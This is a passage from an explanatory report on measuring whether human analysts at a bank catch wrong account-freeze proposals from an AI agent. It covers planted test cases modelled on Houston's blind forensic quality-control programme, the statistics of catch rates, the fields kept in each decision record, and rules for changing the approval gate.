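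The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, runs one of the best-documented programmes of disguised tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the centre's analysts completed 901 fake cases in just over three years and recognised 51 of them as fake. The giveaways included handwriting too neat for a police officer, several blood samples with consecutive case numbers in one batch, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. At Larkfield, the equivalents would be an account with no history before last week, or five customers whose files follow the same template.

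The best test cases come from the agent's own past mistakes. Larkfield can take freezes it later reversed and change the names, dates and amounts so that nobody can recognise the customer. It should include cases where the agent left something out. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, planted subtler errors in financial summaries, such as an out-of-date figure, another company's figure or two transposed digits. The equivalents in a freeze request would be a fraud report that the victim has withdrawn, evidence from another customer's file, and a wrong account number.

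Each planted request needs a clue that an analyst could find by doing her job properly, and a second person should check that the clue is there. In Houston, the unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the samples. In one case, the analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine.

Larkfield should also plant some justified freezes, based on confirmed mule accounts. Otherwise an analyst who refuses every freeze would get a perfect score. Litvak's results don't rule this out, because the study didn't measure false alarms. The drafts in *Counting the Bandages* contained either one wrong figure or none.

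To keep the tests from harming anyone, the bank should use accounts that it owns, and the executing service should recognise them and only simulate the freeze. If the analyst phones the customer, a member of the testing team answers. Nothing about the case may leave the bank, including suspicious activity reports and fraud markers, just as Houston keeps its fake DNA profiles out of the national database. The testers should keep planted cases out of the agent's memory and pause the tests when the real queue is long. The manufacturer could plant a request to isolate a decoy server that no customer uses.

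A separate team should run the tests, as in Houston, where the quality staff report directly to senior management. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Their programme covers six kinds of forensic work, so Larkfield could probably manage with fewer.

### Keeping the staff on side

Houston told its analysts about the programme in advance and promised to treat any failure like an ordinary quality problem. The director gave a $10 gift card to anyone who spotted a fake, and collected a dollar from anyone who wrongly called a real case fake. The analysts enjoyed this, and their explanations helped the testers make better fakes.

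A bank analyst who suspects a freeze request is a test might refuse it even when the freeze is justified, so she should decide on the request first and report her suspicion afterwards.

Managers should get results for the whole team, not for individuals. An analyst who catches eight of ten planted cases could have a true catch rate between about 49% and 94%, which is far too imprecise for a performance review. She should still hear about a missed case the same day, including which clue she overlooked.

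### What 40 planted cases can show

Suppose Larkfield plants 40 bad requests in a quarter and its analysts refuse 34. The catch rate is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 93%. (This is Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for small samples than the simplest textbook formula.)

That is precise enough for some decisions. In the earlier payroll example, the gate is worth about £6,800 at a catch rate of 71% and £8,500 at 93%, compared with £2,500 for an automatic freeze. So if the planted cases are about as hard as real ones, the bank can be confident that the approver is worth having.

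Analysts who miss none of 60 cases could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, because people who miss 5% of cases would get through 60 without a miss about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss. After Houston's toxicologists had completed 189 fake cases, their director could claim with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below 3% for positive samples and below 9% for negative ones, of which there were fewer.

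The 40 cases should arrive at random times on every shift. PCAOB inspectors criticised auditors who tested some of a company's locations and assumed that the others worked the same way, and a night shift is much like another location. Suppose the day shift catches 28 of 30 planted cases and the night shift catches six of ten. The combined catch rate is 85%, but if the night shift handles 40% of real requests, the rate across those requests would be about 80%. The night shift's rate is very uncertain, with an interval of 31% to 83%, so Larkfield should plant more cases at night before it draws conclusions.

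For rare actions, such as freezing a payroll account, the bank will never collect 40 realistic cases. It can rehearse these actions a few times a year instead, although people do better when they know they are being tested.

### Where routine figures mislead

Larkfield's managers will look at the approval rate most often, but a good gate and a terrible one can have the same rate. In both cases below, the analysts approve every justified freeze.

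| Per 1,000 proposals | Good agent, alert analysts | Poor agent, inattentive analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 25 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals refused | 20 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrongful freezes | 5 | 80 |
| Expected catches among 40 planted cases | 32 | 8 |

Planted cases separate the two clearly. They also give a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, because dividing the number of refusals by the catch rate gives the number of wrong proposals. With 20 refusals, a catch rate of 80% implies 25 wrong proposals, and a catch rate of 20% implies 100. The estimate is only as good as the planted cases, and it is too high if some refusals were mistakes. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that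 they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition means that careful analysts aren't flagged merely because they work with a good agent and usually agree with it.

Decision time is useful mainly at the extremes. Nobody reads a full approval screen in four seconds, but a ten-minute decision may include time away from the screen. The number of records an analyst opens is a better sign of effort, and *Counting the Bandages* measured its AI reviewer's effort in a similar way. This count shouldn't become a target, though, or analysts will open records without reading them.

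If analysts amend 30% of freezes to holds, they may be exercising judgement, avoiding a hard choice, or correcting an agent that proposes harsher action than the case warrants. The bank can't tell which from that figure alone, but it can learn more from what happened next, such as how often illicit money left the account after the hold ended.

If few freezes are reversed after complaints, the reason may be that few were wrong, that nobody answers the phone or, as in Michigan, that people never received proper notice. Larkfield should therefore have a second analyst decide a random sample of freezes that nobody complained about, without seeing the first decision. Houston does this with some firearms cases, and the two examiners initially disagreed in eight of 40. Larkfield can use disagreements to choose which cases to investigate, though a disagreement alone doesn't show which analyst was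 right.

To measure harm from delay, the bank can add up the money that left accounts while freeze requests were waiting for approval. This total leaves out money moved through mule accounts that an analyst refused to freeze, unless someone checks those accounts again a few months later. Temporary holds will also lower the total, but they shift some of the harm to innocent customers, so the bank should also report how many hours those customers' accounts were held.

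Averages can hide differences between groups of customers. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully considers the successful candidate but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score. Larkfield's analysts might likewise study business accounts carefully but rush through students' accounts. The random second reviews are a fairer basis for comparing groups than complaints, because some groups complain less. The testers can also plant pairs of cases that differ only in the customer's name or age, though they would need many pairs to detect a modest bias.

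### The record of each decision

Most of these checks are impossible without a good record. For each request, including those that analysts refuse or that lapse, Larkfield should keep:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Request | The exact action, account, type and duration, and any amendment |
| Evidence version | The case file and screen as the approver saw them, with the records she opened |
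| Approver | Her verified identity and her authority at that moment |
| Time | When the request arrived, when she received it, when she decided, and when the action ran |
| Reason | Her decision and the record that influenced it most |
| Digest | The fingerprint of the approved request, with its one-time number and expiry |
| Execution result | What the account system did, and when and why anyone later lifted the freeze |
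| Software versions | The agent's model, the rules and the approval screen in use |

The evidence version is the easiest to lose because case files keep changing. AWS recommends storing the full context before notifying the reviewer, which also preserves it for an auditor. The mark identifying a planted case belongs in a separate file that analysts can't open.

To test the records, the auditor should pick ten freezes and try to reconstruct each one, from the first alert to the customer getting his money back. She should choose them from the account system, because a sample drawn from the approval log would omit any freeze that wasn't recorded there.

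### When to change the gate

The bank should decide in advance what will trigger a change, because a manager with a long queue can always justify waiting for another month's data. If a technical test fails on the live version, or a freeze has no matching approval, Larkfield should immediately stop the agent from restricting accounts and let analysts place freezes by hand until engineers find the cause. The ICO's checklist suggests having a manual or partly manual process ready.

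The catch rate will vary by chance, so Larkfield needs a rule for deciding when a drop warrants investigation. With 40 planted cases a quarter and a normal catch rate of 85%, it could investigate whenever analysts catch 29 or fewer. If the true rate hasn't changed, this rule will cause a false alarm in about 3% of quarters. If the true rate has fallen to 70%, the rule has about a 70% chance of detecting the fall in the first quarter. The investigation should start with the workload, the screen and the shift pattern. If the analysts are overloaded, sending them fewer requests will probably help more than another training course.

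A new model version can make different mistakes, so the old catch rate may no longer apply. Before switching, Larkfield should rerun the technical tests and give the new version a set of past cases with known outcomes. The bank should then lower the agent's limits and base new planted cases on the new version's errors. Since a supplier may change the model without notice, the bank can also run the same set of cases every week and look for sudden changes in the results.

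A new kind of action, such as blocking a customer's online login, should need approval every time until the bank has classified it, tested it and planted cases for it. The same applies when the agent starts using a familiar action on a new group of customers.

Good results should also lead to changes. If random second reviews show that almost none of the agent's short holds are wrong, the analysts are spending time on requests that don't need their review. Larkfield could let the agent place those holds without approval, within a limit, and give the analysts more time for payroll accounts.
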